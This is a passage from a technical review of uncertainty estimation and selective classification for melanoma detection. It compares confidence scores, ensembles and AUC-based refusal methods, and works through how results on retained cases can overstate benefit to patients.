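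Poor calibration does not necessarily harm referral. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, simulated two classifiers that made identical predictions. The calibrated classifier's confidence, c, equalled its true chance of being right, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.02. The overconfident classifier's confidence was 0.9 + 0.1c, so it never fell below 0.9, and its ECE was 0.45.

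To compare how well the two classifiers ranked their errors, Bernhardt and colleagues used what can be called error-detection AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. (The AUC in earlier sections compares melanomas with benign lesions.) Both classifiers scored 0.82, because adding 0.9 and shrinking the scale does not change the order of the scores. They would refer exactly the same cases at any given coverage.

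For the same reason, temperature scaling can't improve the ranking in a two-class task. With three or more classes it can, but only slightly. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives an example in which two images have confidences of 0.576 and 0.512. At T = 3 these become 0.411 and 0.428, so the order reverses. Such swaps require an unusual combination of scores. In the paper's experiments on everyday photographs, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the accuracy on retained cases almost unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot also warn against histogram binning, which replaces all the confidences in a range with one value. This creates ties, so the choice of which tied cases to refer becomes effectively random.

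Calibration matters if the clinic sets its cut-off by Chow's rule, which needs true probabilities, but not if it refers the 20% of lesions the model is least confident about, since that only requires ranking lesions by confidence.

### Repeated predictions

Many networks are trained with dropout, which switches off a random selection of their internal values at each training step. This discourages the network from relying too heavily on any one feature. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs each image through the network T times, with different values switched off each time. The average of the predictions p_t is p̄ = (1/T) Σ p_t. The confidence score is either the highest probability in p̄ or the entropy of p̄.

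*MelanomaNet* (Ilyosbekov, 2025) applies this method to ISIC's 2019 images with ten runs per lesion and flags lesions whose entropy is above a fixed limit. In one example, the network classified a melanoma with 100% confidence, but the entropy over the ten runs was high enough to flag it. The 100% presumably comes from an ordinary run without dropout, since an average of 100% over the ten runs would have zero entropy. Repeated runs can therefore flag a lesion that a single run would not, but the original prediction was right in this case, and the paper doesn't report how many errors the method flags overall.

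A deep ensemble trains several networks separately, each from different random starting values, and averages their probabilities. If the networks disagree, at least some of them must be wrong or unsure. An ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification*, Kurz, Hauser and colleagues reviewed 22 papers from 2016 to 2021 and found that Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles were the most common methods.

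Test-time augmentation keeps the network fixed and has it classify copies of the image that are flipped, rotated, cropped or recoloured. This suits dermoscopy because a skin lesion has no right way up, so a flipped image should get the same diagnosis. Kurz and colleagues describe an experiment on ISIC images in which Combalia and colleagues classified each image 100 times, using altered copies, dropout or both. Using both gave the best accuracy on retained cases. The German hospitals did something similar when they averaged ADAE's scores over repeated photographs.

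Averaging a model's predictions on altered copies of an image works better than measuring how much they disagree. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, made six small changes to each image, such as a two-degree rotation, and used the stability of the prediction as a confidence score. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset (three datasets of everyday images and one of retinal scans), this score had an average error-detection AUC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the highest class probability from a single run. On 14 networks trained on small everyday images, averaging the predictions on flipped and shifted copies gave an AUC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for a single run.

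Their explanation is that stability mostly repeats information already in the first prediction. They prove that a change to the image can flip the label only if the gap between the two highest z values is at most √2 times the overall size of the change in the z values. Labels that flip easily therefore tend to come from predictions whose two highest z values were already close, and the highest class probability is already low for those predictions.

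### Ambiguous images and missing training data

Repeated predictions can help distinguish two reasons for uncertainty. Suppose an ensemble of networks gives two lesions an average melanoma probability of 0.50, and so an entropy of 1 bit. Every network gives 0.50 for lesion A, but for lesion B half the networks give 0.05 and half give 0.95.

Lesion A's image is ambiguous, and every network gives it a probability of 0.5. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty and measure it by the average entropy of the individual predictions, (1/T) Σ H(p_t), which is 1 bit for A. For lesion B this average is only 0.286 bits, the entropy of a probability of 0.05 or 0.95. The remaining 0.714 bits come from differences between the networks' predictions. This is epistemic uncertainty, which usually means that the training data included too few similar lesions. Ilyosbekov instead measures epistemic uncertainty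 by the variance of the predictions, (1/T) Σ (p_t − p̄)².

More training images would help little with lesion A, because the photograph doesn't contain enough information to decide. The clinician needs other evidence, such as the patient's history, a second photograph some months later or a biopsy. For lesion B, the developers should collect more images of that kind and retrain the networks. Until then, the program should refer such lesions to a clinician, who may find some of them easy if they are merely rare in the training data. A single run of an ordinary network can't distinguish the two cases, because it gives only one probability for each lesion.

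The split is much less reliable in practice than this example suggests. In *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) compared five uncertainty methods on images from the ISIC Archive, about 90% of them dermoscopic. The epistemic share of the entropy was 39% with Monte Carlo dropout, 16% with a deep ensemble and 3% with DropConnect, which switches off connections instead of values. It was almost zero with Flipout, which draws the network's weights at random from learned ranges. All the methods used the same test lesions and basic network design, so the differences come mainly from the methods. A clinic could not safely use any one of these figures to decide whether a lesion needs a biopsy or the program needs more data.

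### Distance to training images

Another approach checks whether a lesion resembles the training images of the class that the network predicted. The network's second-last layer describes each image by a list of numbers, and images that the network treats as similar have similar lists. Naushad and Voiculescu, in *Super-TrustScore*, use these lists to build a confidence score for skin lesions from two ratios:

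local score = average distance to the k nearest training images of other classes / average distance to the k nearest training images of the predicted class

global score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

Suppose a network classifies a lesion as benign. If its nearest benign training images are 0.4 away on average and its nearest images from other classes are 0.8 away, the local score is 0.8 divided by 0.4, or 2. If the distances are 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 0.83, and the label is doubtful. The global score compares the lesion with each class as a whole, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the class spreads in each direction. To put the two scores on the same scale, the method subtracts each score's average on a set of trial images and divides by its standard deviation. It then adds the results.

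Naushad and Voiculescu trained a network on HAM10000 to recognise seven diagnoses. On the half of the test images it was more confident about, its error rate was 4.4% when confidence was measured by the highest class probability and 1.9% when it was measured by Super-TrustScore. Both scores came from the same network, so the improvement came entirely from ranking the images better. An ensemble of four networks reached 3.0%. On images from Barcelona, where the network was right only about half the time, Super-TrustScore lowered the error rate from 38.7% to 28.2%, which is still far too high for clinical use.

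Other results for distance scores are less encouraging. Bernhardt and colleagues tested the earlier TrustScore, which uses only the nearest image on each side. It performed well on some datasets and badly on two where the network's internal features separated the classes poorly. In *ShiftGuard*, distance ranked errors less well than the highest class probability, and combining the two was worse than probability alone. Super-TrustScore may avoid some of these problems by using more neighbours, but it needs testing on other skin lesion classifiers.

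### Models trained to refuse

All of these scores can be used with a classifier that learned to answer every case. SelectiveNet instead learns to classify and to refuse at the same time. Alongside the diagnosis, it produces a second output, g, which is near 1 for images it should retain and near 0 for those it should refuse. Training minimises the following quantity:

(average of g × classification penalty) / (average of g) + λ × max(0, target coverage − average of g)²

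The first part is the average penalty on retained images. The second part, weighted by λ, grows when coverage falls below the target. Without this second part, the network could achieve a low penalty by rejecting almost every image. A third output, used only in training, classifies every image so that the network also learns from the ones it would reject.

EC-SelectiveNet, a cost-sensitive variant for skin lesions, trains the same way but then discards the two extra outputs and declines to classify the lesions with the highest expected cost. Suppose a missed melanoma has ten times the cost of a false alarm, and a lesion has probability p of being melanoma. Calling it benign has an expected cost of 10p, calling it melanoma has an expected cost of 1 − p, and the program picks the label with the lower expected cost.

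| Melanoma probability | Cost of "benign" | Cost of "melanoma" | Label | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.50 | Melanoma | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.80 | Melanoma | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | Benign | 0.50 |

If a missed melanoma counts ten times as much as a false alarm, a program that ranks lesions by expected cost would refer one with a melanoma probability of 0.20 before one at 0.50. Entropy would reverse that order. Expected cost peaks at a probability of 1/11, about 0.09, where either label has the same expected cost. This ranking seems closer to what a clinic needs, because entropy treats the two errors as equally bad, but it depends on well-calibrated probabilities. In tests on skin lesions, EC-SelectiveNet did better than networks with standard training, whether the two errors had equal or unequal costs. Training for full coverage, with no cases refused, also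 worked well when the program later refused many, so much of the benefit may not depend on training for a particular refusal rate.

A program can also learn when to refuse a case after its classifier has been trained. In *DEGRE*, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues train a small second network to predict when an ensemble is wrong, using the ensemble's highest average probability and the entropy of its average prediction. They report that on twelve sets of CT, MRI and X-ray images, the error rate on retained cases, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 68% lower than with an ordinary confidence cut-off.

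This gain may not carry over to melanoma. In a two-class task, both inputs depend on the same probability, so the second network can change the order only by rating some high-confidence predictions as riskier than less confident ones. Some of the test sets were also very small. The percentages for one set of head scans imply that it had only about 30 images.

### Which score finds the most errors?

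Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. The scores included Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles, TrustScore and the softmax baseline. None of the others consistently beat the baseline, and the researchers found the same result with two other network designs.

The ensembles classified images more accurately than single networks on all six datasets, but their confidence scores weren't consistently better at detecting errors. A more accurate classifier leaves fewer errors among its retained cases even if its confidence scores are no better, so comparing error rates alone can make the scores look better than they are. Every score had an error-detection AUC above 0.75 on each dataset, which is clearly better than chance. However, with a cut-off that would refer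 20% of the correct predictions, the classifiers still retained a large share of their errors on most datasets.

None of those datasets contained skin lesions, but the 2026 comparison by Koole and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The table shows their results for separating malignant lesions from the rest on about 5,900 test images. DUQ, the last method listed, measures distance to the centre of each class.

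| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Error-detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 91.1% | 0.035 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 92.6% | 0.013 | 0.889 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.7% | 0.043 | 0.877 |
| DropConnect | 92.7% | 0.057 | 0.885 |
| Flipout | 86.8% | 0.020 | 0.842 |
| DUQ | 90.9% | 0.033 | 0.879 |

The methods ranked errors about equally well, except for Flipout, whose training was unstable. Their calibration varied far more and was a poor predictor of ranking. DropConnect ranked errors second best despite having the worst calibration, and Flipout's ranking was the worst even though its calibration was second best. The same lesions also tended to be difficult for the different methods. This limits what a clinic could gain by switching methods, especially as entropy dipped on lesions that nearly all of them got wrong.

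Even so, the ranking was useful. When the ensemble refused its most uncertain 20% of lesions, its error rate on the rest fell from 7.4% to 2.5%, so the refused lesions included about 73% of its errors. No clinician reviewed those lesions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would have diagnosed them correctly.

Rabanser and Papernot measure how far such results fall short of perfect ranking. A classifier with accuracy a that ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one would make no errors on its retained cases at any coverage c up to a. At higher coverage, its accuracy on the retained cases would be a/c. The first section's hypothetical classifier, with 90% overall accuracy, reached 95% on its retained cases at 80% coverage, five points short of the ideal 100%. Rabanser and Papernot trace such gaps to five causes: labels that the image does not fully determine, a network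 too simple for the task, poor ranking, small test sets, and imperfect training or a change in the kind of images.

In their experiments on everyday photographs, ensembles of five networks narrowed the gap the most. This partly revises the 2022 result, but on skin lesions the ensemble's error-detection AUC was only 0.008 higher than the plain network's. Better accuracy and calibration are stronger reasons to use an ensemble. No confidence score can resolve pathologists' disagreements over the labels.

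## How high does AUC rise when uncertain cases are refused?

Refusing uncertain cases can raise AUC as well as lower the error rate. Few studies of dermoscopy images report AUC both before and after refusal, and those that do mostly find gains of 0.01 to 0.03. When melanoma is rare, the most common way of choosing which cases to refuse can lower AUC.

### Selective AUC

Selective AUC is AUC computed on the retained cases only. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, define it for any two classes. For melanoma, the definition is:

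selective AUC = P( h(x₁) > h(x₀), given that g(x₁) = 1 and g(x₀) = 1 )

Here x₁ is a randomly chosen melanoma, x₀ is a randomly chosen benign lesion, h is the classifier's score, and g is 1 for a lesion the program retains and 0 for one it refuses.

Suppose four melanomas score 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30, and six benign lesions score 0.70, 0.45, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The program refuses every lesion with a score from 0.25 to 0.75. The table shows how many benign lesions score lower than each melanoma.

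| Melanoma's score | All lesions | Retained lesions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.80 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.55 | 5 of 6 | Refused |
| 0.30 | 3 of 6 | Refused |
| Total | 20 of 24 | 6 of 6 |
| AUC | 0.833 | 1.000 |

AUC rises from 0.833 to 1.000 at 50% coverage. The classifier has not changed, but a clinician now has to diagnose half of the melanomas.

### Which scores to refuse

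Refusing a lesion removes every pair that includes it from the AUC calculation. AUC rises if the classifier ranks a smaller share of those pairs correctly than of all pairs. In the example, refusing only the melanoma at 0.30, which scores higher than half of the benign lesions, would raise AUC from 20/24 (0.833) to 17/18 (0.944). Refusing only the melanoma at 0.95, which scores higher than all of them, would lower AUC to 14/18 (0.778).

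Pugnana and Ruggieri prove two conditions under which refusal raises AUC. They count a melanoma's rank from the lowest score upwards.

- For a melanoma: rank / number of lesions ≤ AUC × share of lesions that are benign
- For a benign lesion: share of melanomas that outscore it ≤ AUC − 1 / number of melanomas

The first condition picks out melanomas with scores that are too low, and the second picks out benign lesions with scores that are too high. A new lesion's label is unknown, so Pugnana and Ruggieri refuse lesions in the band of scores where both conditions hold. Refusing any lesion in that band raises AUC, whether or not it is a melanoma.

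With many lesions and few melanomas, the band starts near the threshold where sensitivity equals the AUC and ends near the threshold where specificity equals the AUC. For a classifier with an AUC of 0.95, it runs roughly from the threshold that catches 95% of the melanomas up to the threshold that clears 95% of the benign lesions. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so refusing some lesions just outside the band may also raise the AUC.

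This band may be far from 0.5. A rule built for accuracy refuses the lesions whose highest class probability is lowest. In a two-class task, those are the lesions with scores closest to 0.5. If melanoma is rare and the scores are roughly true probabilities, few lesions score that high, and many of those that do are melanomas.

Suppose three melanomas score 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10, and seven benign lesions score 0.15, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. The AUC is 19/21, or 0.905. Refusing the two lesions with scores closest to 0.5 removes the two highest-scoring melanomas, and AUC falls to 5/7, or 0.714. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 still rises, from 80% to 87.5%, because the classifier had missed one of those two melanomas. Refusing the lesions that scored 0.10 and 0.12 instead would give the same accuracy and raise AUC to 1.

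### AUCross

To find the band, Pugnana and Ruggieri developed AUCross, an algorithm that first divides the training data into several parts with the same class proportions. For each part, it trains a classifier on the other parts and uses it to score the cases in that part, so every training case gets a score from a classifier that was not trained on it. It then uses these scores to compute the AUC and the two ends of the band.

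The ends of the band are estimates and vary by chance. To make them more stable, AUCross also estimates them on two random halves of the scores and averages the results. It then gives the estimate from all the scores a weight of about 0.71 and this average the rest. Next, it starts at the middle of the band and refuses equal numbers of cases on either side until coverage falls to the chosen level. Finally, it trains one classifier on all the data, which refuses any new case whose score falls within the refused range.

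Training a network several times takes a lot of computation. A simpler version, PlugInAUC, trains the classifier once and finds the band on a separate set of labelled cases. Pugnana and Ruggieri recommend it for images.

Both methods were tested on nine datasets, none of them medical. The table shows selective AUC for four of these datasets at target coverages of 99% and 75%. The confidence rule ranks cases by the probability of their most likely class and refuses the lowest-ranked.

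| Task | Share of positive cases | Confidence rule | AUCross | PlugInAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (Adult) | 24.6% | 0.928 → 0.958 | 0.929 → 0.963 | 0.928 → 0.962 |
| Pictures of cats (CIFAR-10) | 10.0% | 0.915 → 0.905 | 0.890 → 0.870 | 0.909 → 0.921 |
| Financial distress (GiveMe) | 6.7% | 0.861 → 0.738 | 0.868 → 0.904 | 0.869 → 0.904 |
| Loan default (CSDS2) | 1.8% | 0.585 → 0.536 | 0.616 → 0.635 | 0.587 → 0.592 |

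The confidence rule worked well when about a quarter of cases were positive, but it lowered AUC on the three tasks with fewer positive cases, most of all on GiveMe. The share of positive cases in the loan-default data matches the share of melanomas in ISIC's 2020 training set. However, AUC on the loan data was close to chance and varied by about 0.02 or more between resamples of the test set, so the AUC differences there are weak evidence.

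In the 2023 version of *AUC-based Selective Classification*, Pugnana and Ruggieri suggest that methods built for accuracy fail because they refuse the rarer class more often. SelectiveNet, which learns to classify and refuse at the same time, did worst on the cat pictures. Its AUC fell from 0.896 to 0.408, worse than guessing.

On the cat pictures, AUCross retained 94.5% of cases against a target of 75%, and its AUC fell. On the other eight datasets, its AUC was within 0.01 of the best that any single band of scores could have achieved on the test data. Both AUC methods were less accurate on their retained cases than methods built for accuracy, so a clinic would have to decide whether AUC or accuracy matters more.

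### Before and after on four test sets

*Melanoma Detection with Uncertainty Quantification* (Kim, Gaibor and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed figures for melanoma before and after uncertain cases are refused. It reports 1,296 experiments, which paired each of 24 networks with each of 54 selections from ten public datasets. Five datasets came from the ISIC challenges of 2016 to 2020. The others were the 7-point criteria dataset, PH2, PAD-UFES-20, MED-NODE and a collection from the data-sharing site Kaggle. PAD-UFES-20 and MED-NODE contain ordinary photographs, not dermoscopy images.

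Kim and colleagues started with networks already trained on everyday pictures. They kept the convolutional layers fixed and trained a new final layer to separate melanoma from everything else, using extra copies of the melanoma images because these were rare. After training, each network refused the images whose predictions had the highest entropy, meaning those for which it had spread its probabilities most evenly.

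The next table gives their results for the three best networks on each test set, before and after refusal.

| Test set | Network | Threshold | AUC | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2017 | DenseNet201 | 0.10 | 0.945 → 0.957 | 86.3 → 92.2 | 91.5 → 91.8 | 90.5 → 91.9 |
| ISIC 2017 | DenseNet201 | 0.20 | 0.954 → 0.963 | 87.2 → 94.5 | 90.1 → 96.7 | 89.5 → 96.3 |
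| ISIC 2017 | ResNet152 | 0.20 | 0.939 → 0.944 | 77.8 → 89.6 | 91.7 → 93.9 | 89.0 → 93.1 |
| ISIC 2018 | ResNet152 | 0.15 | 0.910 → 0.927 | 65.5 → 70.9 | 93.1 → 96.4 | 89.9 → 94.2 |
| ISIC 2018 | ResNet152 | 0.20 | 0.911 → 0.945 | 63.7 → 71.7 | 93.4 → 97.9 | 90.0 → 95.8 |
| ISIC 2018 | ResNet152 | 0.20 | 0.917 → 0.946 | 61.4 → 67.7 | 94.3 → 98.5 | 89.7 → 96.0 |
| 7-point | ResNet152 | 0.20 | 0.850 → 0.866 | 65.3 → 65.8 | 90.1 → 97.1 | 83.8 → 89.6 |
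| 7-point | ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.846 → 0.854 | 64.4 → 67.8 | 89.1 → 92.6 | 82.8 → 86.5 |
| 7-point | ResNet152 | 0.11 | 0.851 → 0.863 | 67.3 → 67.0 | 88.1 → 94.3 | 82.8 → 87.5 |
| Kaggle | DenseNet201 | 0.08 | 0.981 → 0.985 | 97.3 → 99.3 | 85.6 → 88.7 | 90.9 → 93.8 |
| Kaggle | DenseNet201 | 0.19 | 0.981 → 0.991 | 98.0 → 98.0 | 89.2 → 96.1 | 93.2 → 97.8 |
| Kaggle | ResNet101 | 0.18 | 0.985 → 0.993 | 98.7 → 99.6 | 87.0 → 95.7 | 92.3 → 97.6 |

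AUC rose in all twelve rows, by between 0.004 and 0.034. The share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 4.6% to 3.7% in the second ISIC 2017 row and from 8.9% to 5.5% in the second ISIC 2018 row. A better classifier can reach an AUC this high without refusing any cases. The winner of the 2018 challenge had a melanoma AUC of 0.949 on every test image, slightly above the best result here after refusal.

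The threshold column almost certainly gives the share of images removed, so 0.20 means about 80% coverage. Kim and colleagues write that rejecting up to 20% of low-confidence predictions improved accuracy on their validation images, and they describe the useful thresholds as 0 to 0.2. The results fit this reading, because the network with the lowest threshold gained the least accuracy on all four test sets. If the threshold were an upper limit on entropy, a lower value would remove more images and should usually increase accuracy more.

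Coverage on the test images may still differ from these values, because Kim and colleagues set each threshold on validation images and do not report how many test images it removed. They chose each threshold to minimise the average of two measures of probability error, not to maximise AUC. The two measures were expected calibration error and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

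On ISIC 2018, refusing a different band of scores might have raised AUC further. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the network with an AUC of 0.911 had a sensitivity of 63.7% and a specificity of 93.4%. A sensitivity of 91% would require a much lower threshold, and even a specificity of 91% requires one below 0.5. The band given by Pugnana and Ruggieri's conditions would therefore lie entirely below 0.5, whereas refusing by entropy removes scores on both sides of it. Kim and colleagues did not test such a band.

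Accuracy can improve while sensitivity does not, as the third 7-point row shows. The row's percentages imply that about a quarter of the lesions were melanomas. Out of 1,000 lesions, the network would have missed about 83 melanomas and raised 89 false alarms. If it refused 11% of the lesions, about 73 missed melanomas and 38 false alarms would remain. Refusal removed more than half of the false alarms but only about an eighth of the missed melanomas, which is close to the 11% of lesions refused.

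Kim and colleagues also report that refusal prevented 353 wrong diagnoses by one network across the test sets, of which 48% were missed melanomas. They count every error on a refused lesion as prevented, although a clinician would still have to diagnose the lesion correctly.

The figures are probably too high. Kim and colleagues chose which of more than a thousand trained networks to list by their precision on the test images, so some of the results will be partly luck. They also don't report checking whether any test images were in the training data, which is a concern because ISIC datasets from different years overlap, according to the survey on lesion segmentation. The network with an AUC of 0.954 on the ISIC 2017 test set had trained on images from all five challenges.

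Comparisons with the challenge winners also suggest overlap. On ISIC 2017, that AUC of 0.954 is far above the winner's 0.868. On ISIC 2018 and 2020, the networks' AUCs were at most 0.917 and 0.907, below the winners' 0.949 in both years. Much more training data could explain the high score on ISIC 2017, but so could copies of its test images in the later datasets.

The Kaggle row that gives the paper's headline accuracy also contains an error. It lists 97.8% accuracy, 98.0% sensitivity and 96.1% specificity. These figures are consistent only if more than 80% of the retained images were positive, but about 45% were positive before refusal. The sensitivity after refusal was probably higher than the paper reports.

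### Studies that report accuracy instead

Most other refusal studies on ISIC images report accuracy after refusal but not AUC. In an early example, *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Mobiny, Singh and Nguyen (2019) trained a network to recognise the seven diagnoses in HAM10000. They kept all images of the same lesion in either the training set or the test set. Averaging ten Monte Carlo dropout predictions per image raised accuracy from 81.4% to 83.6%. Referring the most uncertain 25% of images raised accuracy on the rest to about 90%, and referring 40% raised it to 95%.

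This improvement did not extend to melanoma. Mobiny and colleagues found no significant difference in uncertainty between the melanomas the network classified correctly and those it got wrong, so referring the uncertain ones did not improve its results on the rest. Ordinary moles make up two thirds of HAM10000, so overall accuracy can rise considerably without any benefit for melanoma.

Mobiny and colleagues also estimate that the network and a dermatologist with 80% accuracy would together reach almost 90% accuracy if the network referred about 35% of images. No dermatologist took part. The estimate assumes that dermatologists are as accurate on referred lesions as on others, and the paper acknowledges that referred lesions may be harder.

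*Joint Dermatological Lesion Classification and Confidence Modeling with Uncertainty Estimation* (Lee, Ko and Lee, 2021) reports a larger gain on ISIC 2019 images. Accuracy rose from 79.0% to 89.2% after the network rejected 10% of the images, and to 90.7% after it rejected 20%. The 89.2% figure is impossible if the predictions stayed the same, because even rejecting only errors would have raised accuracy to just 79/90, or 87.8%. Lee and colleagues also sorted the images by uncertainty within each diagnosis, which a clinic could not do without already knowing the diagnosis.

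Two studies from 2026 use a different confidence score, based on how much evidence a network finds for each class. The network gives each of K classes an amount of evidence, e, which is zero or more. Its uncertainty is

u = K / Σ (e + 1)

With two classes and no evidence for either, u is 2/2, or 1. With 17 units of evidence for "benign" and 1 for "malignant", u is 2/20, or 0.1. But 9 units for each class also give a u of 0.1, even though the two classes are equally likely. A program that used u alone would keep that lesion, while one that used entropy would refuse it among the first.

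*Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* (Khan and Ahmad, 2026) uses this score in a system that tries to separate the lesion's features from hairs, ruler marks and lighting. Khan and Ahmad set aside a fifth of the labelled ISIC 2019 images for testing. When the system answered every test image, AUC was 0.972 and accuracy, averaged over the eight diagnoses, was 89.7%. They report accuracies of 93.2% at 90% coverage and 95.1% at 80%. The share of melanomas missed among the retained images also fell. They caution that the system still needs testing at other centres, with other cameras and on more skin tones.

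*Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* (Mahin and Li, 2026) describes a system that combined each image with the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. It predicted whether a lesion needed a biopsy, either for melanoma or for another skin cancer or precancerous lesion. Accuracy was 92.4% on all lesions, 95.1% on the 90% it was most certain about, and 98.2% on the most certain 80%. The 20% of lesions that it referred therefore included about four fifths of its errors.

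Mahin and Li also report that AUC rose as the system referred more lesions, but they show the values only on a graph. Their starting AUC of 0.924 equals the average of the system's sensitivity and specificity. An AUC calculated from yes-or-no labels always equals that average, so Mahin and Li may have used the system's labels instead of its scores.

Koole and colleagues report no AUC for detecting cancer, before or after refusal. They report the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage, which was 1.2% for their ensemble and 1.6% for a plain network. They also tested 3,289 lesions that the archive lists as indeterminate, meaning neither clearly benign nor clearly malignant. All five uncertainty methods gave these lesions higher average entropy than the ordinary test images, so a program using entropy would tend to refer them first.

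### Very high AUCs

Some papers report an AUC close to 1 for systems that answer every image, but refusing the difficult images can also produce one. *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Ensemble Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Classification* (Islam and Ferdouse, 2026) reports a selective AUC of 0.99 for seven diagnoses on HAM10000. Its system, an ensemble of three networks, retained an image only if the prediction's entropy was below 1.0 and the highest class probability was at least 0.7.

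The system retained 1,508 of about 2,003 test images (20% of the collection), a coverage of about 75%. Islam and Ferdouse give no AUC for the whole test set, so the effect of refusal on AUC is unknown. The test set should have contained about 223 melanomas, and the system retained 150 of them. It refused about a third of the melanomas but only 22% of the ordinary moles. It missed 8% of the melanomas it retained.

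In *Uncertainty-aware skin cancer classification using entropy-guided multi-phase ensemble learning*, Mohammed and Hassan report an even higher AUC, 0.997 on ISIC 2019, without refusing any images. A first network measures the entropy of each image. If the entropy is below the validation median, the most confident of several networks decide the diagnosis together; if it is above, a second, more complex ensemble classifies the image. No images go to a clinician, so coverage is 100% and the result doesn't show how much refusal raises AUC.

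The table lists the AUCs reported with and without refusal. For Kim and colleagues, it includes one network per test set, and the coverage figures are based on the assumption that the threshold is the share of images removed.

| Study | Dataset | Coverage after refusal | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | ISIC 2017 | About 80% | 0.954 | 0.963 |
| Kim and colleagues | ISIC 2018 | About 80% | 0.911 | 0.945 |
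| Kim and colleagues | 7-point | About 89% | 0.851 | 0.863 |
| Kim and colleagues | Kaggle | About 81% | 0.981 | 0.991 |
| Islam and Ferdouse | HAM10000, seven diagnoses | About 75% | Not reported | 0.99 |
| Lee and colleagues | ISIC 2019, eight diagnoses | 90% and 80% | 0.919 | Not reported |
| Khan and Ahmad | ISIC 2019, eight diagnoses | 90% and 80% | 0.972 | Not reported |
| Mahin and Li | ISIC and HAM10000, need for biopsy | 90% and 80% | 0.924 | Graph only |
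| Mohammed and Hassan | ISIC 2019 | 100% (no refusal) | 0.997 | Not applicable |

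## What does performance on retained cases leave out?

AUC and accuracy on retained cases cover only the lesions that the program classified itself. They can't show whether referral helps patients, because the referred lesions may include a large share of the melanomas.

### A cohort of 10,000 lesions

Suppose a program scores 10,000 lesions, of which 200 are melanomas. If it has to classify every lesion, it misses 30 melanomas and raises 980 false alarms, for a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. The clinic then lets it leave unclassified the 2,000 lesions it is least confident about, with these results.

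| | Melanoma | No melanoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program calls it melanoma | 90 | 395 | 485 |
| Program calls it benign | 10 | 7,505 | 7,515 |
| Program refers it | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

On the 8,000 retained lesions, accuracy is 94.9%, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 95%. All three are about five points higher than when the program classified every lesion, and a paper could report them truthfully. But the program now finds only 90 of the 200 melanomas by itself (45%), down from 170. Another 100 are referred to the clinician.

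### The clinician's break-even point

Without referral, the program would have missed 30 melanomas. Ten of these are among the retained lesions, and the other 20 are among the 100 melanomas it referred. Referral reduces the number of missed melanomas only if the clinician misses fewer than 20 of those 100, which requires the clinician's sensitivity on them to be above 80%.

| Clinician's sensitivity on referred lesions | Missed by program | Missed by clinician | Total missed | Overall sensitivity |
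|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 40 | 50 | 75% |
| 80% | 10 | 20 | 30 | 85% |
| 95% | 10 | 5 | 15 | 92.5% |

The program's sensitivity on retained cases is 90% in every row, but total missed melanomas range from 15 to 50. In the pooled results of Chen and colleagues, experienced dermatologists using dermoscopy were above the 80% line and primary care physicians were far below it. Referred lesions may be harder to diagnose than those in the studies they pooled.

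The break-even point is the program's sensitivity on the melanomas it refers. Researchers can calculate it from any labelled test set, without a clinician, because they have the program's scores for those lesions. A better confidence score lowers the break-even point. If all 30 of the program's misses had been among the 100 referred melanomas, a clinician with a sensitivity above 70% would have improved on the program.

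Referral also changes the number of false alarms. The program would have raised 585 of its 980 false alarms on the referred lesions. A clinician with a specificity of 80% would raise 380 on the same 1,900 benign lesions, or 205 fewer. If that clinician's sensitivity were only 60%, referral would add 20 missed melanomas and remove 205 false alarms. Referral would then be worthwhile only if a missed melanoma were less than about ten times as bad as a false alarm, and few patients would accept that.

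### How retained-only results mislead

The program in the example refused half of the melanomas but only 19% of the benign lesions. Pugnana and Ruggieri found the same tendency in financial distress data, where 6.7% of cases were positive. After an ordinary confidence rule refused about a quarter of all cases, only 2.1% of the retained cases were positive, which implies that it had refused about three quarters of the positive cases and a fifth of the others. Accuracy on the retained cases rose to 98.0%, but calling them all negative would have been right 97.9% of the time. AUCross, their method for raising AUC, kept the share of positives among retained cases at 6.7%, and its accuracy hardly changed.

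Referring a larger share of melanomas than of benign lesions also lowers the prevalence of melanoma among retained cases, which changes the predictive values. Melanomas make up 2% of the cohort but only 1.25% of the retained lesions. Among retained lesions that the program classifies as benign, about 1.3 in 1,000 are melanomas. At the original 2% prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 2.1 in 1,000. Part of the apparent safety therefore comes from referring melanomas to clinicians.

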